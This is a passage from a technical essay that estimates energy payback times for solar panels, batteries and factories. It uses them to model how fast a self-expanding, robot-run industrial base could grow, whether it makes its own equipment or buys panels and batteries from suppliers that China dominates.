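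| Site | Yearly output per kW of panels | Standard payback | Payback in electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 810 kWh | 0.71 years | 1.14 years |
| United Kingdom | 937 kWh | 0.62 years | 0.99 years |
| United States | 1,541 kWh | 0.37 years | 0.60 years |
| South Africa | 1,808 kWh | 0.32 years | 0.51 years |
| Desert site | 1,930 kWh | 0.30 years | 0.48 years |

If the published value of one year for central Europe is right instead, the desert payback in electricity rises to about 0.83 years. A range of 0.5 to 0.85 years seems reasonable for the panels and their mounting.

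Some published payback times count only non-renewable primary energy, as in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024). This suits a study of how much fossil and nuclear fuel solar power can save, but it would be misleading for a base that made panels with its own solar electricity. The base would use almost no non-renewable energy, so its payback time would look close to zero even if making the panels took most of its electricity.

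### The dispute over what to count

All these figures cover the panels and the equipment around them. Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016), in *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems*, argued that this leaves out much of the energy a solar plant requires from the economy. Energy return on energy invested is the energy a plant produces over its life divided by the energy spent on it. A plant that lasts 30 years and repays its energy in one year has a return of about 30, or slightly less because panels lose output as they age. A plant with a return below 1 never repays its energy.

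For solar panels in Switzerland, Ferroni and Hopkirk calculated an energy return of about 0.8. They estimated that a square metre of panel would produce 2,203 kWh over 25 years but require 2,664 kWh. Making and installing the equipment accounted for 1,300 kWh. The rest came from labour (505 kWh), capital (420 kWh), storage and other measures to handle variable output (349 kWh), and faulty equipment (90 kWh). They converted the money spent on labour and capital into energy using the economy's energy consumption per franc of output.

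Raugei, Sgouridis, Murphy and colleagues (2017) replied that Ferroni and Hopkirk's analysis contained inconsistent methods, outdated data, double counting and calculation errors. They objected that it used wide boundaries for solar and then compared the result with studies of nuclear power that used narrow ones. They recalculated the Swiss case with both narrow and wide boundaries and concluded that the original estimate of energy return was too low by about a factor of ten. Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk (2017) stood by the original conclusion and criticised the reply.

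Much of this disagreement is about data, and newer data support Raugei and colleagues. Ferroni and Hopkirk's 1,300 kWh for the equipment alone is about six times the 215 kWh in the table above, even though the lower figure assumes all the heat is supplied electrically. Adding their full allowances for labour, capital, storage and faults to 215 kWh gives 1,579 kWh, which is less than their own estimate of the panel's lifetime output. Today's panels produce considerably more per square metre.

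The question of boundaries is harder to dismiss, because which energy inputs should count depends on the purpose of the calculation. An investor choosing between power stations can ignore the food, housing and travel of the people who build them, since those people would consume much the same anyway. A self-expanding base has to count the energy its workforce uses, because it must make and power every robot it adds. It also has to store its own electricity, whereas a Swiss rooftop system can rely on the grid.

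The base should count its batteries, factories and robots directly in physical units, and the growth calculation has to include all three. Converting robot purchases into energy through their price would count profits and wages as if they were fuel, and it would count some energy twice if the base also made the robots' steel. The cost of capital needs no energy entry, because interest payments transfer money without using power in the factory.

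### Adding the batteries

A factory uses 36 to 50 kWh to make each kilowatt-hour of battery cells, and producing the graphite, copper, aluminium, lithium compounds and steel container probably adds about 100 kWh. The total is roughly 150 kWh per kilowatt-hour of installed capacity, with a plausible range of 100 to 250. Older studies often gave more than 300 kWh, but they counted electricity as primary energy and described smaller, less efficient factories.

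If a battery takes 150 kWh to make per kWh of capacity, it has delivered that much energy after about 150 full cycles, or five months of nightly use. The comparison is imperfect because a battery stores energy and doesn't produce any. It is better to add the battery's embodied energy to that of the panels and divide the total by the electricity that reaches the factories each year.

The reference base's desert plant without backup supplies about 850 GWh a year.

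| Desert plant for a 100 MW load | Energy to make | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW of panels and mounting | 560 GWh | 0.66 years |
| 1,700 MWh of batteries | 255 GWh | 0.30 years |
| Whole plant | 815 GWh | 0.96 years |

In an off-grid plant, the panels' payback rises from the 0.48 years given earlier to 0.66 years, because the plant wastes surplus power on sunny days and loses some power in its batteries. Using the surplus would shorten the payback. With the higher estimates for both panels and batteries, the whole plant's payback would be about 1.7 years.

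A solar plant that runs factories around the clock therefore has an energy payback time of roughly one year, measured in electricity, which is twice that of the panels alone when all their output is used. Fraunhofer's published figure for grid-connected panels is close to this only by coincidence, because it measures something different. A northern site would have a much longer payback time because it needs more panels.

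### Gas turbines, with and without their fuel

A gas turbine has a far shorter energy payback time. A 25 MW turbine and its generator weigh roughly 200 tonnes. At the refining base's 22 MWh a tonne, making one set takes 4,400 MWh, and the six sets that the reference base needs for reliable power take 26,400 MWh. They supply 100 MW, so they generate that much energy in 11 days. Foundations, pipes and the special alloys in the turbine blades could double the payback time, but it would still be less than a month.

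That calculation leaves out the energy in the fuel. The turbines burn 250 MW of gas to produce 100 MW of electricity, so if the base counts the gas, they never break even. The standard formula counts the 100 MW of electricity as 286 MW of primary energy, the amount the grid would use to generate it. That is 36 MW more than the turbines burn, so they appear to reach payback, but only because the formula compares them with a grid whose power stations are less efficient.

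Leaving out the fuel makes the comparison with solar fairer in one respect, because nobody counts sunlight as an energy input to a solar panel. The base's growth depends on how much of its own output it must give up to keep the plant running. If it buys gas, it gives up money, and the turbines' energy payback time really is only days. If it drills for gas itself, it also has to run the wells, the cleaning equipment and the pumps. Even if that took a quarter of the turbines' electricity, their energy payback time would be about two weeks.

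If the base had to make the fuel, such as hydrogen, from its own electricity, the turbines would only be a form of storage, and the base would still need solar panels or another energy source.

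## How energy payback limits the speed of growth

A base that makes its own solar plant can use only the energy its existing plant produces, so payback time sets a maximum speed of growth. Suppose the base has panels that produce an average of 100 MW, their payback time T is one year, and all their output goes into making more panels. Each additional megawatt takes one megawatt-year of energy to make. At first the base adds panels at a rate of 100 MW a year, but once it has 150 MW, it adds them at a rate of 150 MW a year.

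The base's average power P grows at the rate P / T, where T is the energy payback time in years. Because this rate is proportional to P, growth is exponential, and after t years power has grown by a factor of e^(t/T). Power doubles when t = 0.69 × T, so a base whose panels have a payback time of one year can double its power in about 8.3 months.

The base can double before any panel has repaid the energy used to make it, because each new panel starts generating power as soon as the factory finishes it. January's panels help power the production of February's, and both help power the production of March's. If the owner stored every new panel and switched them all on together, doubling would take the full year.

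### Batteries, factories and robots

Extra panels are little use at night without more batteries, or at any time without more factories and robots to use the power. The system payback time S counts all of them:

S = T + B + M

B is the payback time of the batteries, and M is the ratio for factories and robots introduced earlier. The base also spends some energy on things that don't help it grow, such as goods for sale or weapons. If it reinvests a share g of its energy, its growth rate is:

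r = g / S

The doubling time is 0.69 / r. (Growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 0.4 a year adds up to 49 percent over a full year.)

Suppose T is 1.0 year, B is 0.2 years and M is 0.5 years, so S is 1.7 years, and the base reinvests 80 percent of its energy. Its growth rate is 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.47 a year, and it doubles in 1.47 years. If all the energy were reinvested, the panels alone could double in 0.69 years.

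### Construction lag and wear

Energy spent on a new factory produces nothing until the factory opens. If the lag is L years, the base has grown by a factor of e^(rL) in the meantime, so it has to pay for each addition out of a smaller supply than it will have when the addition starts work. The growth rate then has to satisfy:

r × S × e^(rL) = g

This equation has no simple solution, but the growth rate can be found quickly by trial and error. With S = 1.7, g = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a growth rate of 0.47 makes the left side 1.01, which is higher than g. A rate of 0.388 makes it 0.80, which matches. The doubling time is therefore 1.79 years, about four months longer than without the lag.

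Giving all equipment the same lag is crude, but the result agrees well with a much more detailed model. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that an automated American economy could grow at 0.79 a year without lags. Half-year lags on both buildings and equipment reduce that to 0.58, and the formula above gives 0.59.

Binder also points out that the average lag is about half the construction time, because materials arrive throughout construction. A factory that takes a year to build therefore has a lag of about half a year. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

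Equipment also wears out. If a fraction w of it, measured by embodied energy, fails each year, the growth rate without a lag falls to g / S − w. In the example, losing 5 percent a year raises the doubling time from 1.47 to 1.65 years.

Aging matters less than random breakdowns because most of the equipment in a fast-growing base is new. At a growth rate of 0.4 a year, the base made only 14 percent as many robots five years ago as it makes now. If robots last five years, replacing worn-out robots therefore takes 14 percent of current production. For panels that last 25 years, the share is less than 0.01 percent.

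The wear term also shows when a base could not grow. Lemoine (2025) argues in *Energy and Growth* that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain long-run growth. This can happen either if robots make the panels and robots and energy make the robots, or if the energy return is high enough. In the formula above, the energy return is the average lifetime of the base's equipment divided by S, and the base grows only if this is greater than 1 / g. With an average lifetime of 15 years, the example base has a return of almost 9 and needs more than 1.25. If Ferroni and Hopkirk's return of 0.8 for Swiss panels were right for the base's own plant, the base could not even replace its panels as they wore out.

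### The reference base on its own solar power

The measured values are close to those in the example. For the reference base's desert plant, T is 0.66 years, B is 0.30 and M is about 0.7, so S is 1.66 years. If the base reinvests 80 percent of its energy, it doubles in 1.44 years without a lag, or 1.75 years with a half-year lag. With that lag, growing from 100 MW to 10 GW would take 11.6 years.

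The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvested share (g) | 0.8 | 1.0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.6 years |
| Factories and robots (M) | 0.7 years | 0.35 to 1.4 years | 1.4 to 2.4 years |
| Panels (T) | 0.66 years | 0.5 to 1.2 years | 1.6 to 2.2 years |
| Construction lag (L) | 0.5 years | 0.25 to 1 year | 1.6 to 2.0 years |
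| Batteries (B) | 0.30 years | 0.2 to 0.5 years | 1.7 to 1.9 years |

The reinvested share affects the growth rate most, and the owner can choose it. Binder finds a similar effect for a whole economy, which would double roughly every year if it reinvested everything and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Among the physical inputs, the energy used to make factories and robots affects growth more than the energy used to make panels, though it gets much less attention in arguments about solar power. It is also the least certain input, because nobody has built such factories.

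If all four physical inputs were at their best values, the base would double every 1.1 years and reach 10 GW in about 7 years. If all four were at their worst, it would double every 3.3 years and take 22 years to reach 10 GW.

Binder's input-output tables provide a check because they start from what industries buy rather than the energy used in each manufacturing step. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that an all-electric, solar-powered economy could grow at no more than 0.48 a year, equivalent to an S of 2.1 years. Solar generation alone has a payback time of 1.57 years in those tables, compared with the 0.66 years used here for panels. With Binder's S and the same lag and reinvested share, the reference base would double in about 2.1 years instead of 1.75.

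In the model, the base would grow more slowly if it left out the batteries and ran only in daylight. B would fall to zero, and T would fall to about 0.5 because more of the midday power would go straight to the factories. But the factories would run for only about a third of the day, so M would triple to 2.1. S would rise to 2.6 years and the doubling time to about 2.6 years. Batteries therefore speed up growth when the machines take a lot of energy to make, even though making the batteries also takes energy.

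### Solar breeders

In the early 1980s, the solar company Solarex built a factory in Frederick, Maryland, with solar panels across its sloping roof. People called it a "solar breeder" because it used solar power to make solar panels, according to *BP Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing Plant Closes* (2010). The array was the largest in the world when Solarex built it, according to Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts*. Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring* gives its peak power as 200 kW.

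If the roof averaged 15 percent of its rated power, it produced about 260 MWh a year. With today's methods, that is enough to make about 280 kW of panels, slightly more than the roof held, but 1980s methods took considerably more energy. BP, which later owned the company, wanted its solar business to reach 300 MW by the end of 2008, according to Site Selection's *Maryland Spotlight*. Making that many panels in a year would take more than a thousand times the energy the roof produced. The factory illustrated solar breeding, but a roof of that size could not have powered commercial production. BP announced in 2010 that it would close the site and demolish the building.

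NASA considered a much more complete system in a 1980 study. According to *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the study team tried to identify every function a machine system needs to copy itself, and to find out whether lunar materials and known processes could supply them all. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the proposed factory at 100 tonnes, with a copying time of one year.

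At the refining base's 22 MWh a tonne, making 100 tonnes of machinery in a year would take an average of only 250 kW, so energy would not have been the hardest part of the proposal. If a copy of the factory starts work only once it is complete, growth does not compound during the year, and the doubling time equals the copying time.

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a solar array in the desert, tended by small specialised robots they called auxons. Some would scrape up soil and carry it to electric furnaces, and others would turn the metals and silicon extracted there into panels and more robots. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the robots would be 10 to 30 cm long and run on electrified ceramic tracks, and their number would double every three to six months.

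Doubling in six months requires an energy payback time, S, of at most 0.72 years, even if the system reinvests everything and has no lag. In that time, a square metre of today's panels in a good desert produces about 320 kWh. Making and mounting it takes around 215 kWh if electricity supplies all the heat, which leaves about 105 kWh for the furnaces, tracks and robots. This is tight but conceivable. Doubling in three months would allow only 160 kWh in total, less than the panel alone needs. Panels in 1995 were about half as efficient as today's, so even doubling in six months was very optimistic with the technology of the time.

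The popular account of the proposal also has an arithmetic problem. Bass writes in *Robot, Build Thyself* that an array the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. North America is about 32 doublings larger than a football field, so covering it at that rate would take 16 years. Covering it in ten would require doubling every 3.7 months.

Bass reports that Lackner and Wendt looked for a fundamental bottleneck and never found one. But Freitas and Merkle note that Lackner and Wendt did not show that desert soil could supply every material their machines would need. The proposal relied on common elements because extracting a rare element from ordinary soil means processing far more soil than the machines will use. This raises the machines' embodied energy, which slows the growth of any solar-powered base.

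### When the solar industry used more energy than it made

The solar industry has already grown faster than its own output could have supported. A solar industry that grows at a rate r with an energy payback time T uses r × T times as much energy on expansion as its panels produce. If r × T is above 1, the industry consumes more energy than it supplies. In 2008 the engineer Joshua Pearce called this effect "energy cannibalism" in a paper on how quickly nuclear power could reduce carbon emissions.

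*Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (Dale and Benson, 2013) tested this for solar panels. It collected estimates of the energy needed to make and install panels, tracked how that energy had fallen over time, and compared the industry's total energy use with the output of all installed panels worldwide. Unlike a payback time, which describes a single system, this comparison covers the whole industry.

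*New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (pv magazine, 2013) reports that five years earlier the PV industry had used 75 percent more energy than it produced. With a payback time of three years, for example, this would imply a growth rate of 0.58 a year. Dale and Benson concluded that the industry had probably become a net producer in 2012. The energy for the earlier growth came mostly from fossil fuels, according to Golden's *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (2013).

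One year's energy surplus does not repay the deficits of earlier years. Low-tech Magazine (2015) argued that the solar industry's cumulative energy balance was still negative, because manufacturers made panels in places with dirty electricity and customers installed them in places with too little sun. This is compatible with the result of Dale and Benson, who also expected the industry to need several more years to repay its accumulated energy debt. Dale made a similar point about location, telling SciTechDaily that Germany then had about 40 percent of the installed market although its sunshine "isn't that great".

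A later study by Louwen and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2016) put the cumulative break-even point somewhere between 1997 and 2018, a wide range because the early data are uncertain. World solar capacity has recently grown by roughly 30 percent a year, and a typical panel made today takes about 0.7 years to generate the energy used to make it. Making new panels therefore now takes a little under a fifth of the energy that existing ones produce each year.

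The solar industry could run an energy deficit for years because coal and gas plants covered it. An off-grid base with no fuel supply could draw down its batteries for a few hours, but over a year it cannot use more energy than it produces, so g / S is a hard limit for it.

### *The Industrial Explosion* and its critics

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast a robot economy could grow in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Their calculation uses payback in money, not energy. They find that American manufacturing takes about two years to add as much value as its factories and equipment are worth.

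Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure to account for the higher cost of fast construction, and for automated factories that could run day and night and be better managed by capable AI. They conclude that the number of robots might initially double in about a year or less.

A second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that figure assumes cheap access to existing factories. Including the cost of new factories and removing the cost of human management gives an estimate of about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method. Elsewhere in the essay they give a looser estimate of "a few years".

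The first estimate is slightly too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats payback time as doubling time. With continuous compounding, equipment with a payback time of 2.1 years can double in 1.4 years. But Davidson and Hadshar do not calculate how quickly solar panels could reproduce. In their essay, they discuss energy mainly as a final limit, when robots would use a substantial part of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

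A reader raised this omission in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* at the forum LessWrong. Citing a review that gave energy payback times of one to four years, the reader argued that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and several years once storage and factories were included. The one-year minimum is wrong, because growth compounds and because some panels now generate the energy used to make them in less than a year. But the reader was right that batteries and factories lengthen the doubling time considerably. They make up 60 percent of S for the reference base. The base doubles in 1.75 years, which is closer to the reader's view than to the essay's estimate of a year or less.

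Another commenter estimated that machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, and concluded that an automated industry could double in several months to a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a payback time of four months to three years, so the conclusion is somewhat optimistic. The commenter also expected the whole system's doubling time to be about twice the payback time of its panels. On the measured values, S is 2.5 times T, and the base's doubling time is 2.7 times T.

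The essay's analysis assumes 100 percent reinvestment, according to an author's reply in the comments. Today's economy reinvests only about 20 percent of its output, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long. The growth formula gives the same result when there is no lag. A private base could reinvest far more than a country does because it has no population to feed. But every drone it makes for use or sale lowers g, so having weapons early means having less industry later.

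Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the reference base halved S after every three doublings, it would reach 10 GW in 8.7 years instead of 11.6. The improvement is fairly modest because most doublings happen before S has fallen much, and because a half-year construction lag matters more as growth speeds up.

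### Panels designed for fast copying

A commenter who defended the essay pointed out that no law of physics requires a payback time as long as a year. Duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a couple of days. Most of the mass of today's panels helps them survive outdoors for decades, but a base that doubles every year or two gains little from the later decades.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar design optimised for speed, which replaces the glass panel with a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, generate the power. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film needs to last only one year and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with 10 kg per square metre for the glass in an ordinary panel.

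For storage, Binder uses batteries that release energy by turning iron into a rust-like compound and store it by reversing the reaction. They return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium batteries, but take far less energy to make. The system, including the batteries and a 1,000 km power line, pays back the energy used to build it in 10.4 days.

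At the fastest growth rate, the factories that make the power system add about eight days. The total of 18.7 days gives a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 days with construction lags. Binder's calculation has the same structure as the reference base's, but derives the factory term separately for each of 36 processes.

These results cover only the power system and the factories that build it. The reference base also has to copy its machine tools, robots and computers, so the results do not mean that it could double every two weeks. Suppose it adopted the film and the iron batteries but kept ordinary factories. T and B together would fall to about 0.03 years, but M would still be 0.7, so the base would double in about 11 months instead of 21. To double much faster, it would also need far lighter factories and shorter construction times.

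The design exists only as a calculation. Nobody makes double-layer perovskite panels at commercial scale, and laboratories have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, when it needs to last a year. The critic who cited payback times of one to four years accepted that they could fall a long way, but expected fragility to set the limit, because panels must survive windstorms. A private group could reasonably plan on ordinary silicon panels, because relying on the film would mean completing a major research programme before growth could begin.

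### When something else sets the pace

Energy is the tightest limit on growth whether a base burns fuel or runs on solar, but by a much wider margin with solar. Binder's tables give each industry a payback time, the time it takes to produce enough of its own product to expand. With today's mix of fuels, the payback time is 0.111 years for oil and gas extraction and 0.082 years for power generation, compared with 0.079 years for machine tool manufacturing. Switching to solar raises the figure for power generation to 1.57 years, about 20 times the figure for machine tools.

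If the energy supply took no energy to build, T and B would be zero in the growth model. An M of 0.7 would still give a doubling time of almost six months, even with full reinvestment and no lag, which is close to Binder's result for an economy with free energy. A base that burned purchased gas would be close to this case, and its growth would depend mainly on how quickly machines could make more machines.

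If robots could not do every job, the need for human workers could slow growth more than either energy or machines. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone released from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. This applies to a country, which already has a large workforce, but a private base starts with few employees and has to hire the rest. If it needed one person for every 20 robots, it would employ 500 people at 100 MW and 50,000 at 10 GW. It would have to hire half of the 50,000 during the last doubling, in less than two years, and would lose much of the independence from human workers that made the scheme plausible.

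Running out of materials is less likely to limit the base's growth. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder doubles the equipment needed for all mining and drilling, and the growth rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. Most of that reduction comes from oil and gas. Realistic increases in the equipment needed for metals lower the rate by about 0.02.

The time needed to open mines is a bigger problem. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* cited averages of more than ten years to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. A co-author of the essay replied that a three-year construction time does not prevent yearly doubling, because a builder can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

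The reply is correct, but it leaves out how much of the base's output must go into building mines early. At a growth rate of 0.4 a year, a base grows 2.8-fold in the 2.6 years between starting a mine and opening it. The base is therefore only about a third of its later size when it starts the mine, so the mine takes nearly three times as large a share of its output as it would at the later size. A base that bought ore or metal from existing mines would avoid most of this burden.

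The small scale of the panel and battery factories would also be a problem at first. In its first year, the reference base would need to add about 290 MW of panels and 820 MWh of batteries to grow at its central rate. To make these itself, it would have to produce polysilicon, wafers, cells, glass and battery materials in far smaller quantities than a modern plant does, and small plants generally use more energy per unit of output. Until it had built all of these factories, it could expand its power supply only by buying equipment from outside.

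## Growing on purchased panels, batteries and fuel

A base that buys solar panels does not have to supply the energy used to make them, because power stations and furnaces elsewhere, mostly in China, have already supplied it. How fast the base's power supply can grow therefore depends on how much equipment it can afford, obtain and install, rather than on energy payback.

### Adding imports to the growth model

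Let X be the embodied energy that the base imports each year in panels, batteries and other goods, measured in megawatt-years (one megawatt-year is 8,760 MWh). It adds to the energy that the base reinvests from its own supply:

dP/dt = (g × P + X) / S

Here dP/dt is the rate at which the base's average power P grows. The time it takes to grow from P₀ to P₁ is:

t = (S / g) × ln[(P₁ + X / g) / (P₀ + X / g)]

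With S rounded to 1.7 years, g at 0.8 and no construction lag, the reference base takes 9.8 years to grow from 100 MW to 10 GW on its own. If it imports 100 megawatt-years of embodied energy every year, as much as it generates in its first year, it takes 8.1 years.

The imports save so little time because they stay the same size while the base grows.

| Doubling | Imports' share of energy spent on growth, at the start | Time without imports | Time with imports |
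|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 MW | 56% | 1.47 years | 0.78 years |
| 1 to 2 GW | 11% | 1.47 years | 1.35 years |
| 5 to 10 GW | 2% | 1.47 years | 1.45 years |

In the long run, a steady import of this size has the same effect as starting with 225 MW instead of 100 MW. It saves at most about 1.7 years, however long it continues.

Imports that grow with the base have a much larger effect. If the base bought all its panels and batteries, it would need its own energy only to make factories and robots, so S would fall to M, or 0.7 years. With a half-year construction lag, it would double in 11 months instead of 21, and reach 10 GW in about 6 years instead of 11.6.

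At that speed the base would also spend more than $700 million on power equipment in its first year. The reference base reinvests four-fifths of its output. If it buys its metal and chips, the remaining fifth comes to about 44,000 tonnes of machinery over the same year, allowing for the base's growth. Selling all of it at $20 a kilogram would bring in about $880 million. This would cover the panels and batteries but probably not the metal and chips as well, so the owners would have to put in more money or sell machines that the base could have used to grow.

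Burning purchased gas has the same effect as importing embodied energy. A gas plant that delivers a steady 125 MW, with 80 percent of its output reinvested, adds 100 megawatt-years of energy for growth each year. The fuel costs about $37 million a year, and the turbines cost a little over $200 million, excluding spares. Importing the same amount of energy embodied in finished solar plants costs about $650 million a year. Burning gas directly in furnaces for heat is cheaper still, at about $12 million for 100 megawatt-years of gas.

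A fixed gas supply also meets a smaller share of the base's energy needs as the base grows, and increasing the supply requires more wells or a larger pipeline. A base with access to gas might therefore use it to make its first solar panels, much as the solar industry expanded on coal power.

### How the purchases compare with world output

The table shows the desert plant without backup at three sizes. The inverters turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, and the transformers change its voltage. Their sizes are rough estimates.

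| Equipment | 100 MW base | 1 GW base | 10 GW base | World output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.6 GW | 6 GW | 60 GW | 878 GW |
| Batteries | 1.7 GWh | 17 GWh | 170 GWh | About 1,600 GWh |
| Solar inverters | 0.5 GW | 5 GW | 50 GW | About 550 GW |
| Transformers | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW | More than 1,500 GW in China alone |
| Cost of whole plant | $0.63 billion | $6.3 billion | $63 billion | |

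The panel figure is for solar cells and comes from *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026). The battery figure is a McKinsey estimate of demand, reported in Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*. The inverter figure is inferred from the 698 GW of panels installed worldwide that year, a total reported in *Snapshot 2026* (de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026).

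Even the 10 GW base would need 7 percent of one year's panels, and it would spread its purchases over several years. If it doubled every 11 months, it would buy about 32 GW of panels in the year before it reached full size. Manufacturers could easily supply that. Jäger-Waldau estimates that panel factories could make 1,635 GW a year, nearly twice what they produced, though many older lines are no longer competitive. Demand may also be falling. PV Tech reports that the trade association SolarPower Europe expects 8 percent fewer installations in 2026.

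Batteries are scarcer. In that last year the base would buy about 92 GWh, roughly a third of all the grid and building storage installed worldwide in 2025, which Jäger-Waldau puts at 247 to 315 GWh. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts that global storage deployments will be 45 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). Some extra supply could come from car battery makers. Cars took 1.2 TWh of batteries in 2025, more than 70 percent of all those deployed, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), and several American and Korean manufacturers have begun moving production from cars to storage.

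Demand has already raised battery prices. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey found storage batteries cost $89 per kilowatt-hour before installation, 23 percent more than a year earlier. The rise adds about $29 million to the cost of the reference base's first power plant, and the costs in the table include it. Where the base buys its batteries affects the cost more than this rise does. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives average prices across all battery types of $88 per kilowatt-hour in China and $145 in North America, and puts Tesla's Megapack 3, a complete storage unit with its own inverter, at about $278. The first plant's batteries would cost $470 million before installation if bought as Megapacks, compared with about $230 million including installation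 at the world price.

Transformers would probably cause delays before they caused a shortage. The largest transformers can take more than two years to arrive in the United States because utilities and data centres are ordering so many. A 100 MW site can avoid using the largest transformers, since medium-voltage cables can carry its power a few kilometres. A single 10 GW site would cover 1,200 square kilometres and need high-voltage lines, so splitting the base into many smaller sites would make its electrical equipment easier to buy.

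### How quickly the panels could go up

Builders already install solar farms fast enough for the early stages. At Al Dhafra, a 2 GW solar farm in Abu Dhabi that opened in 2023, up to 4,500 workers installed about 10 MW of panels a day. At that rate, the reference base's first 600 MW would take two months, not counting site preparation and electrical work. At Khavda, in a salt desert in western India, the developer Adani Green switched on its first 551 MW within a year of starting work, and the site passed 5 GW in 2025.

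National construction rates are much higher. China installed about 93 GW of solar in May 2025, or 3 GW a day, as developers rushed to finish before less favourable pricing rules took effect.

The base's last doubling would add 30 GW of panels. To finish in 11 months, the base would have to install about 90 MW a day, nine times the rate at Al Dhafra. At the same productivity, that would take about 40,000 workers. A group that depends on robots to avoid hiring people would also need robots to install the panels.

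Robots have done some of this work on a small scale. In 2023 the American company Terabase Energy used a mobile field factory to assemble 17 MW of a solar farm in Arizona. By mid-2024 the power company AES had installed nearly 10 MW with its Maximo robot and was planning to reach 100 MW the next year. In 2025 a machine from the Chinese company Leapting mounted almost 10,000 panels, or about 6 MW, at the Culcairn solar farm in Australia.

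Leapting says its robot can mount 60 panels an hour. If each robot kept up that rate for 20 hours a day, about 120 robots could mount the panels for the last doubling, so mounting is unlikely to limit the base's growth. Crews also have to drive steel posts, dig trenches, lay and connect cables, and test the result. Separate machines can drive the posts, but people still do most of the wiring. The forecast that robots could build whole solar farms therefore depends on the same general-purpose robots that the factories need.

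### China's control of the supply

Chinese companies dominate nearly every step of solar panel and battery production. China accounted for 92 percent of the world's solar cells and 97 percent of its wafers in 2024, according to China Photovoltaic Industry Association figures reported in *Beyond Rare Earths* (Kim, 2026). The IEA puts China's share of batteries at well over 80 percent in 2025 and notes that European and American battery factories import most of their components, mainly from China. According to Reuters, the ten largest makers of solar cell production equipment are all Chinese.

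The Chinese government has recently begun to restrict this trade, and Elon Musk's companies have been the most prominent buyers affected. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla wanted to buy $2.9 billion of equipment for making solar panels from suppliers including Suzhou Maxwell Technologies. Officials then visited Maxwell. Two industry sources told the *Washington Post* that the authorities instructed the company that month to stop negotiating with Musk's companies and not to sell them anything for the time being. Kim explains that there was no formal ban, but companies feared the consequences of ignoring the instruction.

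The pressure may have reached signed contracts too. TaiyangNews' *Solar Trade In Focus As China & EU Weigh New Curbs* cites Chinese media reports that provincial officials discussed stopping deliveries to American customers. The reports, which rely on unnamed sources, mention an agreed order for equipment to make 10 GW of panels a year and a 40 GW order still under discussion. Reuters found that other Chinese companies were still negotiating with American buyers and shipping equipment to them in April, so the cut-off was incomplete.

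In October China's government proposed formal controls on 12 solar manufacturing technologies. AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of the technology for some thin wafers, perovskite cells and large-scale production of polysilicon granules, and restrict exports of the technology for TOPCon and other advanced cells. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters already have to register some transfers.

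*Beyond Solar Panels* (2026) points out that the proposal does not cover finished panels. China exported more than 350 GW of them in 2025, according to Jäger-Waldau, and Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026) reports that solar shipments doubled in March 2026, partly because of war in the Middle East and a new export policy. In 2025 China also announced licensing rules for high-end batteries and battery materials, then paused them until November 2026. The rules similarly left out ordinary storage batteries, which fall well below the threshold of 300 watt-hours per kilogram, but they covered graphite, cathode materials and some of the machines for making cells.

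China's controls therefore most affect a base meant to make its own power equipment. A base that only buys panels and batteries faces higher taxes and prices but, so far, no ban.

### Could suppliers cut the base off?

A single manufacturer has little power over a small buyer. The reference base first needs 600 MW of panels, which is an ordinary order for a solar farm and less than a thousandth of world panel output. Many companies could fill it, and after years of overproduction they are short of customers, so if one refused, another would probably accept.

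Maxwell's experience suggests that a government can do much more. A few conversations interrupted a multibillion-dollar order from one of the world's best-known companies before any rule existed. If the Chinese government applied the same pressure to panels and batteries, a buyer that needed tens of gigawatts a year would be unable to get them elsewhere. A base inside China would avoid export controls, but the Chinese government could stop it more directly.

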